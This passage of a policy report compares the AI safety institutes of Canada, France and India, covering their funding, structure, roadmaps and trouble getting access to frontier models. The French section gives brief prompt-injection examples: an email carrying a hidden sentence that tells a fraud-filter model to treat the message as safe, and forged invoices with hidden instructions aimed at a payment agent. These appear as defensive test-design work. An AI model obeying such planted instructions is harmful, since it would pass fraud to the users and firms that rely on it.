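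The CIFAR programme has come closer to testing models than the office has. Davidson counts a Vector Institute study of the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models as part of the programme's work. Outside researchers can do such studies on models already on the market, and the results are useful to anyone choosing a model for a hospital or a bank, but this work does not give the government early access to new models.

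Canada may be able to learn about frontier models indirectly, through Britain. In October 2026 the two governments renewed a partnership on AI security that dates from May 2024. The text, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted under the title *Great Britain*, commits them to regular exchanges on frontier AI capabilities and test methods. They have so far agreed only to explore staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluation activities". A Canadian tester seconded to the British institute could learn a great deal in a few months, but Britain might need the developers' consent before it let a visitor see an unreleased model.

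### A new government and more money

Ministers had presented CAISI alongside a voluntary code for developers of generative AI and a proposed law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill containing the act was already stuck in committee. It died soon after CAISI opened, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament in January 2025, ending the session and its unfinished bills.

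Mark Carney, also a Liberal, succeeded Trudeau in March and appointed Solomon to the new post of AI minister in May. Solomon promoted AI to Canadian businesses, promised regulation that was "light, tight, [and] right", and told BetaKit that he would not revive the act. In early 2026 Canada still had no federal AI statute, as the law firm BLG noted in *A Turning Point For AI In Canada In 2026?* (2026).

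CAISI did not need the act to do research, but without it, no federal AI law sets out what must happen if CAISI finds a dangerous fault in a model. CAISI can advise a minister, who can summon the company, as Solomon did with OpenAI.

The new government kept the institute and promised to enlarge it. Carney launched ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 4 June 2026. It includes C$50 million for CAISI to track emerging risks, advance technical research and conduct "transparent evaluations of AI models". The strategy also promises privacy and online safety laws and a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products. Its chapter on safety includes no successor to the act and does not say who will run the scheme.

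The announcements are easy to confuse, particularly since two of them are for the same amount.

| Announced | Amount | Purpose | Period | New money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | C$50 million | Setting up CAISI | Five years | Yes |
| November 2024 | C$27 million | CIFAR's research programme | To March 2029 | No, apparently part of the first C$50 million |
| July 2025 | C$1 million | Britain's Alignment Project | Not stated | Probably not, since it went through CIFAR |
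| June 2026 | C$50 million | Expanding CAISI | Not stated | Probably |
| December 2026 | C$2 million | Cybersecurity research | Not stated | Unclear |

The second C$50 million is probably new money. The strategy says that Canada "will invest" it to expand the institute, and BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* counts it among the week's new commitments, but the strategy does not call it additional or give a period for it. If it were spread over five years, like the strategy's C$50 million for a job-matching service, it would add C$10 million a year, the same as CAISI's original average. The unofficial AI Governance Tracker's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* puts the whole strategy at roughly C$2 billion in new money over five years, which would be consistent with the C$50 million being new, but it does not list CAISI's share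 separately.

On 3 December 2026 Solomon announced CAISI's most recent funding, C$2 million to study AI-enabled attacks, strengthen the security of AI agents and develop tools that detect threats earlier. Global News (2026) reported that, days before the announcement, an apparent attack on the government's online export control system had affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and some 125,000 documents. Solomon did not say whether the C$2 million was new money or the first part of the C$50 million promised in June.

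### What the early critics wanted

da Mota and Cass-Beggs welcomed CAISI a month after its launch but doubted that it would concentrate on the gravest dangers. They wanted it to give priority to risks on a global scale, such as people losing control of advanced AI or using it to cause mass harm. They also wanted part of its research to cover governance, including who should decide whether a developer may build a system with dangerous capabilities and how governments should respond together in an emergency.

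Others wanted nearly the opposite. Before the launch, Cohere's head of government affairs, Melika Carroll, had urged CAISI to focus on "real-world risk and applications". She argued that start-ups would be more willing to accept tests of things their customers cared about, such as privacy, security and bias. CIFAR's Elissa Strome tried to accommodate both sides, saying that bias and disinformation needed urgent work but that the institute "can't ignore" existential risks.

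The record since then is closer to Strome's position than to the critics'. The Alignment Project, Bengio's grant and the government's work on autonomous agents all bear on whether people can keep control of advanced systems. But the two Solution Networks, apparently the largest Canadian awards of 2025, went to work on courtroom evidence and dialect bias. Both are real problems, and a faked recording could lead to a wrongful conviction, but neither is the kind of global danger da Mota and Cass-Beggs had in mind. Judging by the published projects, their first doubt was largely justified.

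They were also right about governance research. ISED summarizes the first ten grants as work on misinformation, trustworthy models and real-world safety. The project on courtroom evidence also raises a legal question, but a domestic one. ISED describes no project on who should permit dangerous systems or how governments should act together.

In September 2026 Solomon convened a meeting of like-minded ministers on AI safety, and three days later Carney signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN General Assembly. The next day Solomon said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts about setting up an international body for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). He and Carney have since promoted the proposed body as a "global technology stability board".

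Their model is the Financial Stability Board, through which governments monitor the world's financial system and recommend changes but cannot enforce them. A similar board for technology would go beyond the network's work on test methods. It would also need reliable information about frontier models, which Canada has so far had trouble getting from one company.

On 3 December Solomon said the world needed such a body "very quickly". When reporters asked whether its creation was confirmed or still theoretical, he replied, "We're working with our allies."

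## How does France run an institute without creating a new body?

France built its AI safety institute from existing organisations. The Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) joins four public bodies under the direction of two government offices. Fabien Le Voyer, who directs the AI programme at one of the four bodies, explained in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) that INESIA has no legal personality. It therefore cannot sign a contract, hire anyone or own a computer in its own name, so one of its members or the state has to do so instead.

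Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI and digital affairs, launched INESIA on 31 January 2025, a few days before the Paris AI summit. France had belonged to the network since November 2024, and INESIA became its contribution to it.

### Four members and two supervisors

Two offices steer INESIA, according to LNE (2025). One is the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which coordinates security policy for the prime minister. The other is the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), the economy ministry's department for business. They gave INESIA three missions: to measure the performance and reliability of AI models, to make advanced models secure, and to support regulators.

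INESIA's members bring different skills. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency within the SGDSN, already publishes security advice for generative AI, helps public bodies protect their AI systems, and works on certifying security products that contain AI. Inria, the national computer science institute, has coordinated the research side of French AI strategy since 2018. Its task in INESIA is to lead a research programme and bring in the universities.

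LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory, has the longest record of testing. It has worked on AI for more than 15 years and carried out over 1,500 evaluations of systems that process language, recognise images or control robots. Most of those systems were probably much narrower than today's frontier models, but a measurement laboratory's practices are still useful for testing the newer models. In the network's pilot exercise, three teams got three different scores from the same model, which was largely a measurement problem.

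PEReN, a centre of expertise in the economy ministry, gives regulators technical help with digital companies. It has already worked with an Inria project called RegalIA, which builds tools to detect how platforms such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb set prices and rank offers. This experience is useful for evaluating AI because these platforms, like AI developers, do not show outsiders their code.

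### Why France did not create an agency

The economy ministry gave fuller reasons for creating an institute than for the form it took. In an announcement quoted in Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), the ministry argued that people would need tools to guarantee AI's security before they could use it in sensitive fields such as medicine and education. Chappaz likewise said, as Indiplomacy reported, that understanding the models would build trust and let everyone use AI with confidence. The ministry said of the institute's form only that INESIA would bring together the national specialists "without creating a new legal structure" and let France play a full part in the network.

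Le Voyer gave a more practical explanation. Inria had held agreements with each of the other three members for several years, and the four had been working together on AI evaluation for over a year. INESIA would give them a common strategy. On this account, the government was adding a name and two supervisors to existing cooperation.

The think tank Institut Montaigne had proposed a different design in January 2024. Its *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA* proposed a French AI authority with evaluation at its centre, and pointed to the British and American focus on the national security risks of frontier AI. A new authority would probably have needed its own budget, premises and director, and perhaps a vote in Parliament, whereas INESIA needed only an announcement.

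The government still presented INESIA as something new. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a dossier from the government's Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, called it "a first in Europe", although Britain had opened its institute 15 months earlier. The claim makes more sense if it refers only to national institutes inside the EU.

### What France gains and what it risks

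Reusing existing bodies saved time. Canada took seven months to get from a budget to a launch, and seven more to award its first grants. Less than two weeks after INESIA's launch, the network presented its joint tests in Paris, with French contributions on cybersecurity and language. But the French specialists must have done much of the work for these tests before INESIA existed, so their contributions are good evidence that the members had relevant expertise but only weak evidence that joining them together added anything.

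For the summit, Inria and LNE also worked with the AI company Hugging Face and others to prepare a public ranking of models' performance in French. One of its tests used questions from the baccalaureate, the French school-leaving exam. Such a ranking could help a company choose a model for French customers, but the company would learn little about whether the model was dangerous.

A less obvious advantage is that INESIA is close to the top of the state. In October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron devoted a whole defence council to AI. He uses these meetings to settle matters such as nuclear deterrence and intelligence. Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace* noted that the SGDSN prepares them. If INESIA's members found something alarming in a model, the SGDSN, as one of their supervisors, would know how to bring it to the president.

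The first risk is that INESIA's funding is unclear. LNE named France 2030, the state's investment plan, as a supporter of INESIA but gave no sum, and neither Inria nor the ministry announced one with the launch. According to the French Sénat, the SGDSN has €318 million to spend in 2026, €23 million more than the year before, but that figure also covers ANSSI's ordinary work, so it doesn't show how much INESIA receives. Canada's C$50 million may be modest, but outsiders can compare it with what the Canadian institute produces.

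INESIA also depends on staff who have other jobs. A French cybersecurity bill would extend security obligations from 6 economic sectors to 18, covering about 15,000 organisations, and ANSSI would check that they comply. The National Assembly had still not debated the bill in full session by mid-October 2026. Once it passes, ANSSI will have a legal duty to inspect organisations such as hospitals but not to test AI agents, and its managers may have to choose between the two.

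INESIA's leadership is also divided between two supervisors, the SGDSN and the DGE, with no single director. The absence of a separate legal structure does not fully explain this, because ANSSI also sits inside a larger secretariat but has its own chief, Vincent Strubel, and, according to ANSSI (2026), offices on four sites. The SGDSN exists to protect the country and the DGE to help French business grow, so they could easily disagree about publishing a bad result for a French company. There is no public sign that they have, but if they did, it would be hard to know whom to hold responsible.

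### The roadmap for 2026 and 2027

INESIA adopted its first detailed programme in February 2026, a year after its launch. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* (2026) reported that the members had been active in 2025 but had not set out their main lines of work. The programme has eleven projects in three groups, which follow the three missions from the launch, and a cross-cutting strand that serves all of them.

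| Part of the programme | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Support for regulation (four projects) | Testing tools for national regulators; quarterly DGE briefings on the EU's AI Act; an open-source library for testing detectors of AI-generated content; the SEPIA security evaluations |
| Systemic risks (three projects) | Independent evidence on the gravest risks; tests of AI agents; a stronger French role in the network |
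| Performance and reliability | Open competitions on particular evaluation tasks, with details still to come |
| Cross-cutting strand | Following new research; annual scientific meetings; shared software and hardware for testing |

The project on the gravest risks is closest to the original purpose of an AI safety institute. LeMagIT described it as a counterweight to the developers' own analyses, and said outsiders generally have to rely on what developers tell them about nuclear, biological and chemical threats and offensive hacking. This slightly overstates the problem, since the British and American institutes had tested for some of these dangers since 2024. Still, a French minister who wanted to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon would have had to rely on a company or a foreign government.

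SEPIA, short for *Sécurité des produits IA*, deals with attacks on AI products. ANSSI has led it since 2025, with Inria and LNE. The defence ministry's AI agency and the licensed laboratories that test the security of computer products in France also take part.

Suppose a company sells an email fraud filter that uses a language model. A fraudster might hide a sentence in an email telling the model to treat the message as safe. The SEPIA team first catalogues known attacks of this sort, which it had begun to do by February 2026, and the defences against them. It then designs evaluations and penetration tests, in which a tester tries to get past the defences as an attacker would. Outside auditors will run those tests, and LeMagIT expected ANSSI to certify the auditors.

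This fits what ANSSI already does. ANSSI's *Cybersécurité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle* defines the security of AI systems by analogy with that of other systems, to establish which weaknesses count and how to fix them. The arrangement could also cover many more products than a small team of officials could test. It would not show whether a model can help a hacker attack someone else, which was a main concern of the British and American tests. A certificate may also become outdated quickly, because new attacks keep appearing and companies often replace the model inside a product.

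The project on AI agents uses the same method as the project on the most serious risks. The members plan to identify the most relevant research, list and assess ways of reducing the risks, and build test datasets. For an agent that reads a firm's mail and pays its invoices, they might collect forged invoices containing hidden instructions. They could then test a defence, such as requiring a person to approve every new payee, and count how many forged invoices the agent still pays and how many honest suppliers have to wait.

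France has some experience here from the network's July 2025 exercise on agents. The equipment may be harder to obtain than the ideas, since a realistic test needs a mock mailbox, a mock bank and a way to record everything the agent does. The cross-cutting strand is responsible for building shared software and hardware, so a delay there would probably hold up the agent tests. INESIA also hopes to share its results with other institutes, depending on the network's plans.

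Anne Le Hénanff, Chappaz's successor, said the programme gave INESIA a "clear and ambitious" course. LeMagIT was more critical, noting that the most important products had no public delivery dates. This is a serious weakness in a two-year plan, because nobody outside INESIA can tell whether the agent tests are late until the roadmap expires at the end of 2027.

### Helping to enforce the AI Act

INESIA has two jobs that most other institutes do not combine. It represents France in the network, and it gives scientific help to the authorities that enforce the AI Act, the EU law that regulates AI according to risk. Le Voyer considered this the major difference between INESIA and its foreign counterparts, which concentrate on the dangers of advanced models. INESIA also has to supply measures and test methods for the ordinary AI systems that the law regulates.

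Those systems must meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, including those on accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and transparency. France named at least 16 national regulators in September 2025 to enforce the law, and INESIA is meant to provide them with tools. Unlike INESIA, a regulator can fine a company or order a product off the market, and it may use an INESIA test to decide whether to do so.

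The Act makes the European AI Office responsible for supervising general-purpose models, including frontier models such as GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, as Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) noted. If a French firm sells software that sorts job applications and is built on another company's language model, a French regulator checks the software while the AI Office supervises the model. Article 92 also lets the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but INESIA has no equivalent right.

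Given this division, INESIA's wide remit looks sensible but slightly awkward. INESIA is most useful legally for everyday systems, where French regulators need help. For frontier models, its members can do research, advise the AI Office or ask a developer to cooperate. Their staff is limited, and regulators with cases to decide may press them harder for help than researchers worried about future models do.

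They have more time than they expected. When INESIA published its programme, the Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and Digital Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, SAP and Meta, argued that the necessary standards would not be ready. The EU has since postponed some of those rules to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A regulator will therefore not need every test this year, but INESIA's current programme ends just as the first postponed rules take effect.

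### Cooperation with Germany, and a puzzling adjective

On 17 July 2026 the French and German governments met in Bonn and agreed that their evaluation bodies would work together more closely on the most advanced models. INESIA, its two supervisors and the German AI Safety and Security Institute took part. The agreement connects the two countries outside the network, of which Germany is not a member.

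They also promised to strengthen the AI Office's expertise and to promote their cooperation in the EU, NATO and the United Nations. Their stated aim is for Europe to be able to evaluate advanced models itself, rather than leave the task to private laboratories or foreign authorities. Alliancy found no projects or money in the declaration, so for now it is a statement of intent. The plan is reasonable, since two countries that share a regulator in Brussels gain little from developing the same tests separately.

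Alliancy's report on the meeting called INESIA a "future" institute, although INESIA had adopted a programme five months earlier and its members had been testing models since 2025. The reporter may have made a mistake. The word could also reflect a plan to turn INESIA into a separate organisation, but the French announcements that autumn do not mention such a plan. INESIA appears to have kept the same legal form until at least early December 2026.

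### More money, but for Inria

INESIA's funding has changed a little more than its status. On 22 September 2026, Inria announced a €13.5 million research programme under France 2030 to evaluate the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), a notice from a French research information service, presents it as Inria's programme and does not name INESIA. It is very probably the research programme that Le Voyer listed among INESIA's missions in February 2025. If so, the announcement came almost 20 months later.

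The money is not a budget for the institute, since Inria runs the programme and the notice specifies no share for ANSSI, LNE or PEReN. Three months earlier, the state had launched a more expensive computing research programme, worth €25 million, to reduce the environmental footprint of digital technology, according to Secrétariat général pour l’investissement and Inria's *France 2030 : lancement d’un programme de recherche pour un numérique écoresponsable* (2026).

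### Getting hold of the models

French evaluators will need more than money to examine the models that matter most. Alliancy's *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence* reports that Bruno Sportisse, Inria's chief executive, discussed the problem at a press conference in November 2026. He wanted Inria to develop its own test benches to give developers a reason to talk to it. He also wanted closer relations with developers, which he said would require scientific and technical credibility. He added that few experts had foreseen how fast the systemic risks would grow.

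His remarks suggest that INESIA's largest research member did not yet have the access it wanted. He also described a circular problem in which developers will cooperate with evaluators who have good tests, but evaluators need to work with the best models to develop those tests.

Testers can learn a great deal without a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, by giving the model tasks and studying what it does, as the network's members did with a closed model in 2025. With the weights they can do more, such as examining the model's inner workings or retraining it to see what it would do without its safeguards. Alliancy's account therefore goes too far in treating evaluation as utopian if developers withhold information such as the weights.

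France could start testing many of the models made by Mistral, its leading AI developer, without anyone's permission, because their weights are public. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with AI risk, ranked Mistral last of nine companies for risk management, according to AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. Mistral objected that the ranking penalised open-weight models, whose users can add their own safeguards. A public French evaluation could help settle the argument, if the DGE were willing to accept the result.

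Foreign models are harder to get access to, and the developer does not always decide who can use them. In early June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to let no foreign national use its Mythos model, and Anthropic took it offline until the government lifted the ban at the end of the month. During those weeks, even excellent relations with Anthropic would not have given a French tester access to Mythos.

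Macron sought broader promises on 9 November 2026, when he gathered eight other heads of state or government, the US Treasury secretary and the leaders of seven AI companies, according to the Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026). The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Developers who sign it agree to make it easier for qualified independent experts to carry out evaluations, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Signatories also agreed to build a common evaluation framework that draws on the network's work, and to put non-sensitive results in a public repository.

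OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The complaint seems fair in INESIA's case, because a general promise to help independent experts does not specify which experts get access to which models, or when. French officials would still have to negotiate those terms with each company, and INESIA could not sign the resulting agreement itself.

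## Does India's institute exist yet?

India announced an AI safety institute on 30 January 2025, but in October 2026 an official responsible for it still spoke of its formal establishment as a future event. The planned institute has a name, a design, a share of a small budget and a group of research projects, most of which predate the announcement. There is no public sign that it had a director or had tested a frontier model by early December 2026.

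### What the ministry asked in October 2024

On 7 October 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) held a meeting about what an Indian institute should look like. People who knew about the discussion described it anonymously in Hindustan Times' *Govt mulls setting up Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Abhishek Singh, the senior official in charge of the IndiaAI Mission, led the meeting. The mission is a five-year government programme that pays for computing power, Indian AI models and training.

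MeitY had sent questions in advance to technology companies including Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI; industry bodies such as Nasscom; several of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs); and civil society groups such as Access Now. The questions covered the institute's objectives and structure, how it could develop safety tools suited to India, who its partners should be, how it should work with them at home and abroad, and what part it should play in global discussions of standards.

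The ministry wanted to know how to work with foreign institutes. Its questions, as reported, did not cover what those institutes' tests had found or which parts of their design had worked.

Two weeks later, Jameela Sahiba of The Dialogue, an organisation that the ministry consulted, discussed how to design the institute in *India's AI Safety Institute* (2024). She admired the British institute for working like a start-up inside government, the American one for its large consortium, and Singapore's for its attention to transparency about AI content. She recommended a hub-and-spoke structure for India, with good funding and strong researchers. She wanted the institute to concentrate on how industries such as health care, finance and logistics use AI, whereas the British institute had concentrated on the most capable models.

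Participants in the October meeting agreed that the institute should not regulate. It could write standards and a voluntary toolkit for companies, and its research could inform later policy, but none of its frameworks would be binding. They had not settled where to put it. The ministry was one possibility, but some thought a university such as an IIT would give it more independence. At least one participant wanted the institute to start with a narrow mandate so that the work would not overwhelm it.

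The government disclosed less in Parliament. On 20 December 2024 Derek O'Brien, a member of the upper house, asked whether the institute would advise rather than regulate, and how the government would choose its members. MeitY's four-page reply, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), lists 27 planned training laboratories and confirms that the consultation took place, but it addresses neither question.

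### A hub inside the IndiaAI Mission

The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute less than two weeks before the Paris AI summit. The bigger news on that occasion was that the government was offering access to more than 18,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, and inviting proposals for Indian foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products depend on.

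According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the mission would "incubate" the institute under its Safe and Trusted pillar, one of the mission's seven parts. The institute would have a hub and spokes, like Canada's. More than a year later, IndiaAI advertised for someone to run the hub from New Delhi, and the advertisement, *Director* (2026), gives the fullest description of the hub's work. The hub is to develop guidelines and standards, oversee tests of AI models, commission research, watch for new risks and represent India abroad. The tests would include red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

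Universities, research bodies, start-ups and companies become spokes by taking on projects. The mission publishes a list of themes, invites organisations to submit an "expression of interest", and selects projects to support. Before it announced the institute, it had chosen eight projects this way and opened a second round for proposals on watermarking and labelling AI content, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress-testing tools and deepfake detection.

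This is a sensible way to use existing expertise in a large country. It also means that the first spokes were working before there was a hub, so they are poor evidence that the institute exists.

The hub's location may cause trouble later, because the IndiaAI Mission pays for Indian foundation models and an institute inside the mission would have to examine models that the mission had funded. An official could find it awkward to publish a bad result for a model that the minister had just launched. The participants who wanted to put the institute in a university had a good argument, although a university that also receives mission money would still have some of the same problem.

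### Twenty crore rupees

Indian budgets use the crore, which is ten million. The Financial Express (2026) gives the mission's five-year budget by component, and the shares below are calculated from its figures.

| Component | Crore rupees | Share of the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
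| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Total | 10,371.92 | |

The Safe and Trusted pillar gets about one rupee in every 500 of the mission's budget. The mission set aside five times as much for overheads and contingency, and almost a hundred times as much for building models. The pillar's 20.46 crore rupees is roughly £1.9 million at the exchange rate Hindustan Times used in 2024, whereas Britain started its taskforce with £100 million.

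The institute can count on even less than this. At the October 2024 meeting, Abhishek Singh reportedly said that about 20 crore was available for the institute, but that is the budget of the whole pillar, which also has to cover the research projects. If the hub and the projects share the money over five years, they have about 4 crore a year between them, or less than £400,000. That might pay for a few small research grants and a handful of staff, but hardly for a laboratory that tests frontier models.

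He added that the mission could move money to the institute from its other parts. The mission should have money to spare. In its first full financial year, which ended in March 2025, it spent only 19.25 crore, although the government had allocated it 551.75 crore. It spent less that year than the safety pillar is due to receive over five years. Partway through the next year, the government cut the mission's budget from 2,000 crore to 800 crore. The whole mission was slow to spend, so a lack of money was probably not the main reason for the institute's slow start.

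### What the projects are

Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said in October 2026 that 13 projects were in place under the pillar. MeitY had named the first eight in its parliamentary reply of December 2024. The other five probably came from the second round.

One of the first eight projects, at IIT Jodhpur, is about machine unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular information without retraining it from scratch. If a model has learned a patient's medical history from a leaked file, deleting the file does not remove what the model learned, and retraining a large model can be very expensive. A reliable way to unlearn would help with privacy and perhaps with removing dangerous knowledge, but researchers also need a way to check that the information is gone and not just harder to extract.

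Civic Data Labs runs ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for "participatory" audits of algorithms, in which the people affected by a system help to examine it. If a state government used software to decide who qualifies for a food subsidy, the auditors could ask applicants which decisions looked wrong and why. Applicants might raise cases that developers would never think to check, such as a village where half the families share a surname.

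Of the eight projects, Track-LLM is the closest to the usual work of an AI safety institute. Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a university, is developing the framework with the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre to assess the transparency and risks of large language models. The centre is also a partner in two other projects, on privacy and on fairness, so some of this research might be used in official technical standards.

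The eight deal mainly with bias, privacy and explanation, and none has a title that mentions weapons, offensive hacking or loss of control over advanced AI. Ordinary Indians may already have these problems with AI, and Sahiba's advice to concentrate on applications would lead to a similar list. But a government worried about how the next frontier model might help criminals would learn little from the eight.

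It is also hard to find out what the projects have produced. The parliamentary reply lists titles and institutions. Fifteen months later, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reported that the eight projects were "underway", and in October Shrivastava said how many there were. None of these accounts names a finished tool or a test result. Some of the teams may well have published papers or software, but the government has not presented a record that outsiders could use to judge the pillar.

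### Working, or still to be constituted?

In its issue of 16–31 March 2026, New India Samachar said that the institute "is working to build AI safety, security, and trust". A reader could easily take this to mean that India had a functioning institute.

The wording closely follows IndiaAI's January 2025 announcement, in which the institute "will work" with academia, start-ups, industry and government towards safety, security and trust. The magazine also repeated the eight projects and the themes of the second round. It seems to have restated a 14-month-old plan in the present tense, and it offered no director, staff or test as evidence that the institute had been set up.

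The job advertisements are better evidence, because an applicant needs to know what the job involves. IndiaAI was accepting applications for the director's post until 2 June 2026. The duties included "finalisation of its scope of work", making the hub-and-spoke model operational and recruiting a team. So sixteen months after the announcement, the institute had no settled scope and no team.

A second advertisement suggests that little had changed by the end of the summer. IndiaAI's *General Manager* (2026), which had a deadline of 21 September, sought someone to run the Safe and Trusted pillar and "support the establishment and build-out" of the institute, including its institutional design. The general manager would also lead the evaluation of AI models, a task the earlier advertisement had given to the institute's director. Perhaps the two are meant to work together, or perhaps the mission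 did not want to wait for the institute before it started testing.

Shrivastava spoke at a conference in New Delhi on 7 October 2026, exactly two years after the consultation. Ayush (2026) reported in *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* that the mission intended to add more projects after "the formal constitution of the AI Safety Institute". The quoted words are the reporter's paraphrase, but they are consistent with the advertisements. A week earlier, Rudra Chaudhuri, a vice president at the policy initiative Global Innovation Square, had argued in the Hindustan Times that India needed a working institute immediately because the country could not yet test frontier models for itself.

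The mission's chief executive, Abhishek Singh, who had led the consultation, left the ministry, and his post stayed vacant until June 2026. His successor, Saurabh Vijay, also runs the authority that issues India's national identity numbers, and Hindustan Times' *India AI Mission gets new CEO* described the mission as an "additional charge". Shrivastava became chief operating officer the same month, according to Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission appoints Saurabh Vijay as CEO, Sudeep as COO* (2026). New managers with other duties would have needed time to take over a half-finished plan, but this does not explain the delay in the 16 months before they arrived.

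France's INESIA also has no legal personality, but the French government chose that arrangement, and INESIA's four members have staff, a joint programme and a record of testing models. India has yet to decide its institute's legal form, among other things. Formally constituting the institute might require only a ministry order that names the members and sets their tasks, but the government has not explained the delay.

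### Two committees and a paper on regulation

MeitY has been quicker to set up other bodies. In November 2025 the government released its AI Governance Guidelines, which set out seven principles and make recommendations in six areas, including institutions. A year later, Mint (2026) found progress on several of the recommendations. In April 2026 the ministry set up an AI Governance and Economic Group to coordinate policy between ministries, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise it.

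The first group consists of senior officials, including the government's principal scientific adviser and its chief economic adviser. The ministry's top civil servant chairs the expert committee, which includes two IIT academics and representatives of industry bodies. According to Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight*, the committee is to assess new AI capabilities and identify risks and gaps in regulation.

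This overlaps with the institute's planned job of watching for new risks and advising the government. A committee is much easier to create, since its members already have salaries and offices, but it has no means of testing a model. If a company told the committee that its new model would not help anyone break into a bank, the members could question the company but would have no independent test result to check its answer against.

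The Indian government may need an institute soon. In October 2026 Vaishnaw said that the government had decided how it would regulate AI and would publish a consultation paper the next month, covering AI safety and cybersecurity among other subjects, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*. On 25 November the ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, said that the regulation papers were in their final stages, according to ANI's *MeitY Secretary Confirms Government AI Regulation Papers Coming Soon*. In the reported remarks, neither man gave the institute a role.

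In 2024, officials expected the institute's research to help the government write its AI policy, but the rules now look likely to come first. The paper could still help the institute by giving it a clear legal purpose and a reason to hire people. It would be a bad outcome, though, if India required developers to assess their models but had nobody able to check the assessments.

### A benchmark of India's own

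Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained more bluntly at the conference where Shrivastava spoke that the world's most populous country "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Ayush's report includes no reply from the mission. Vatsa's own institution holds the programme's grant for machine unlearning.

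Chaudhuri had written six days earlier that work on "India-first" benchmarks was under way, but he did not name any. Both men could be right if none of that work was finished. Chaudhuri also thought a benchmark was only as useful as the institution able to run it. A university can publish a good set of questions, but somebody then has to put them to each new model, check the answers and explain the results to officials.

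India has good reasons to want tests in its own languages. A benchmark written in California might test whether a model produces racial insults but include no questions about caste. Translation alone would not fix that, because the questions would still be about race.

Marking is also a problem because the automated judges in the network's exercises were often unreliable in Telugu and Hindi. An Indian company that relied on one could believe its chatbot was safe when a Telugu speaker would immediately see that it was not.

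The government already accepts the general point about language when it builds models. Krishnan argued in NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI* that India needs models specific to its culture and languages, and it would be odd not to apply the same reasoning to foreign tests. Chariot-1, a mission-funded model launched in November 2026, works in English and ten Indian languages, whereas the network has tested models in two.

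Research of this kind can arguably be done without a new institute. Universities can test public models, and the network tested in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institution. But officials who must decide whether to buy or restrict a model need somebody to test it on time and repeat the tests when the developer updates it, and research grants seldom provide for that.

Chaudhuri also pointed to the armed forces, which are considering AI for uses ranging from payroll to targeting. He argued that the company selling such a system should not be the only one to test it. This is a strong reason to have a government tester, but much of the work would be secret, and the announced network of start-ups and universities is not well suited to that. He also compared the institute's importance to that of India's atomic energy commission and space agency, and 20 crore rupees is very little for a body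 that important.

For frontier models, India also needs the cooperation of foreign developers, and it has some contacts to build on. Anthropic already works with the national computer emergency team on cyber defence, and in December 2026 it announced a small laboratory in India to apply its models to public problems in areas such as health care and farming, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to launch frontier AI lab in India to support development goals*. The announced projects do not include independent tests of the models by an Indian body.

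### Why is India outside the network?

No official explanation for India's absence from the network is known, and it is unclear whether India asked to join or whether the members invited it. The lack of an institute cannot be the whole reason, because other members joined without one and IndiaAI could probably have counted as a government-mandated office.

The network's origins may be part of the answer. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, India joined 26 other countries and the EU in a ministerial statement on AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) saw this as a sign of political interest in an Indian institute. But India did not sign the separate statement of intent that led to the network. When the founding members met in San Francisco, India had held one preliminary consultation.

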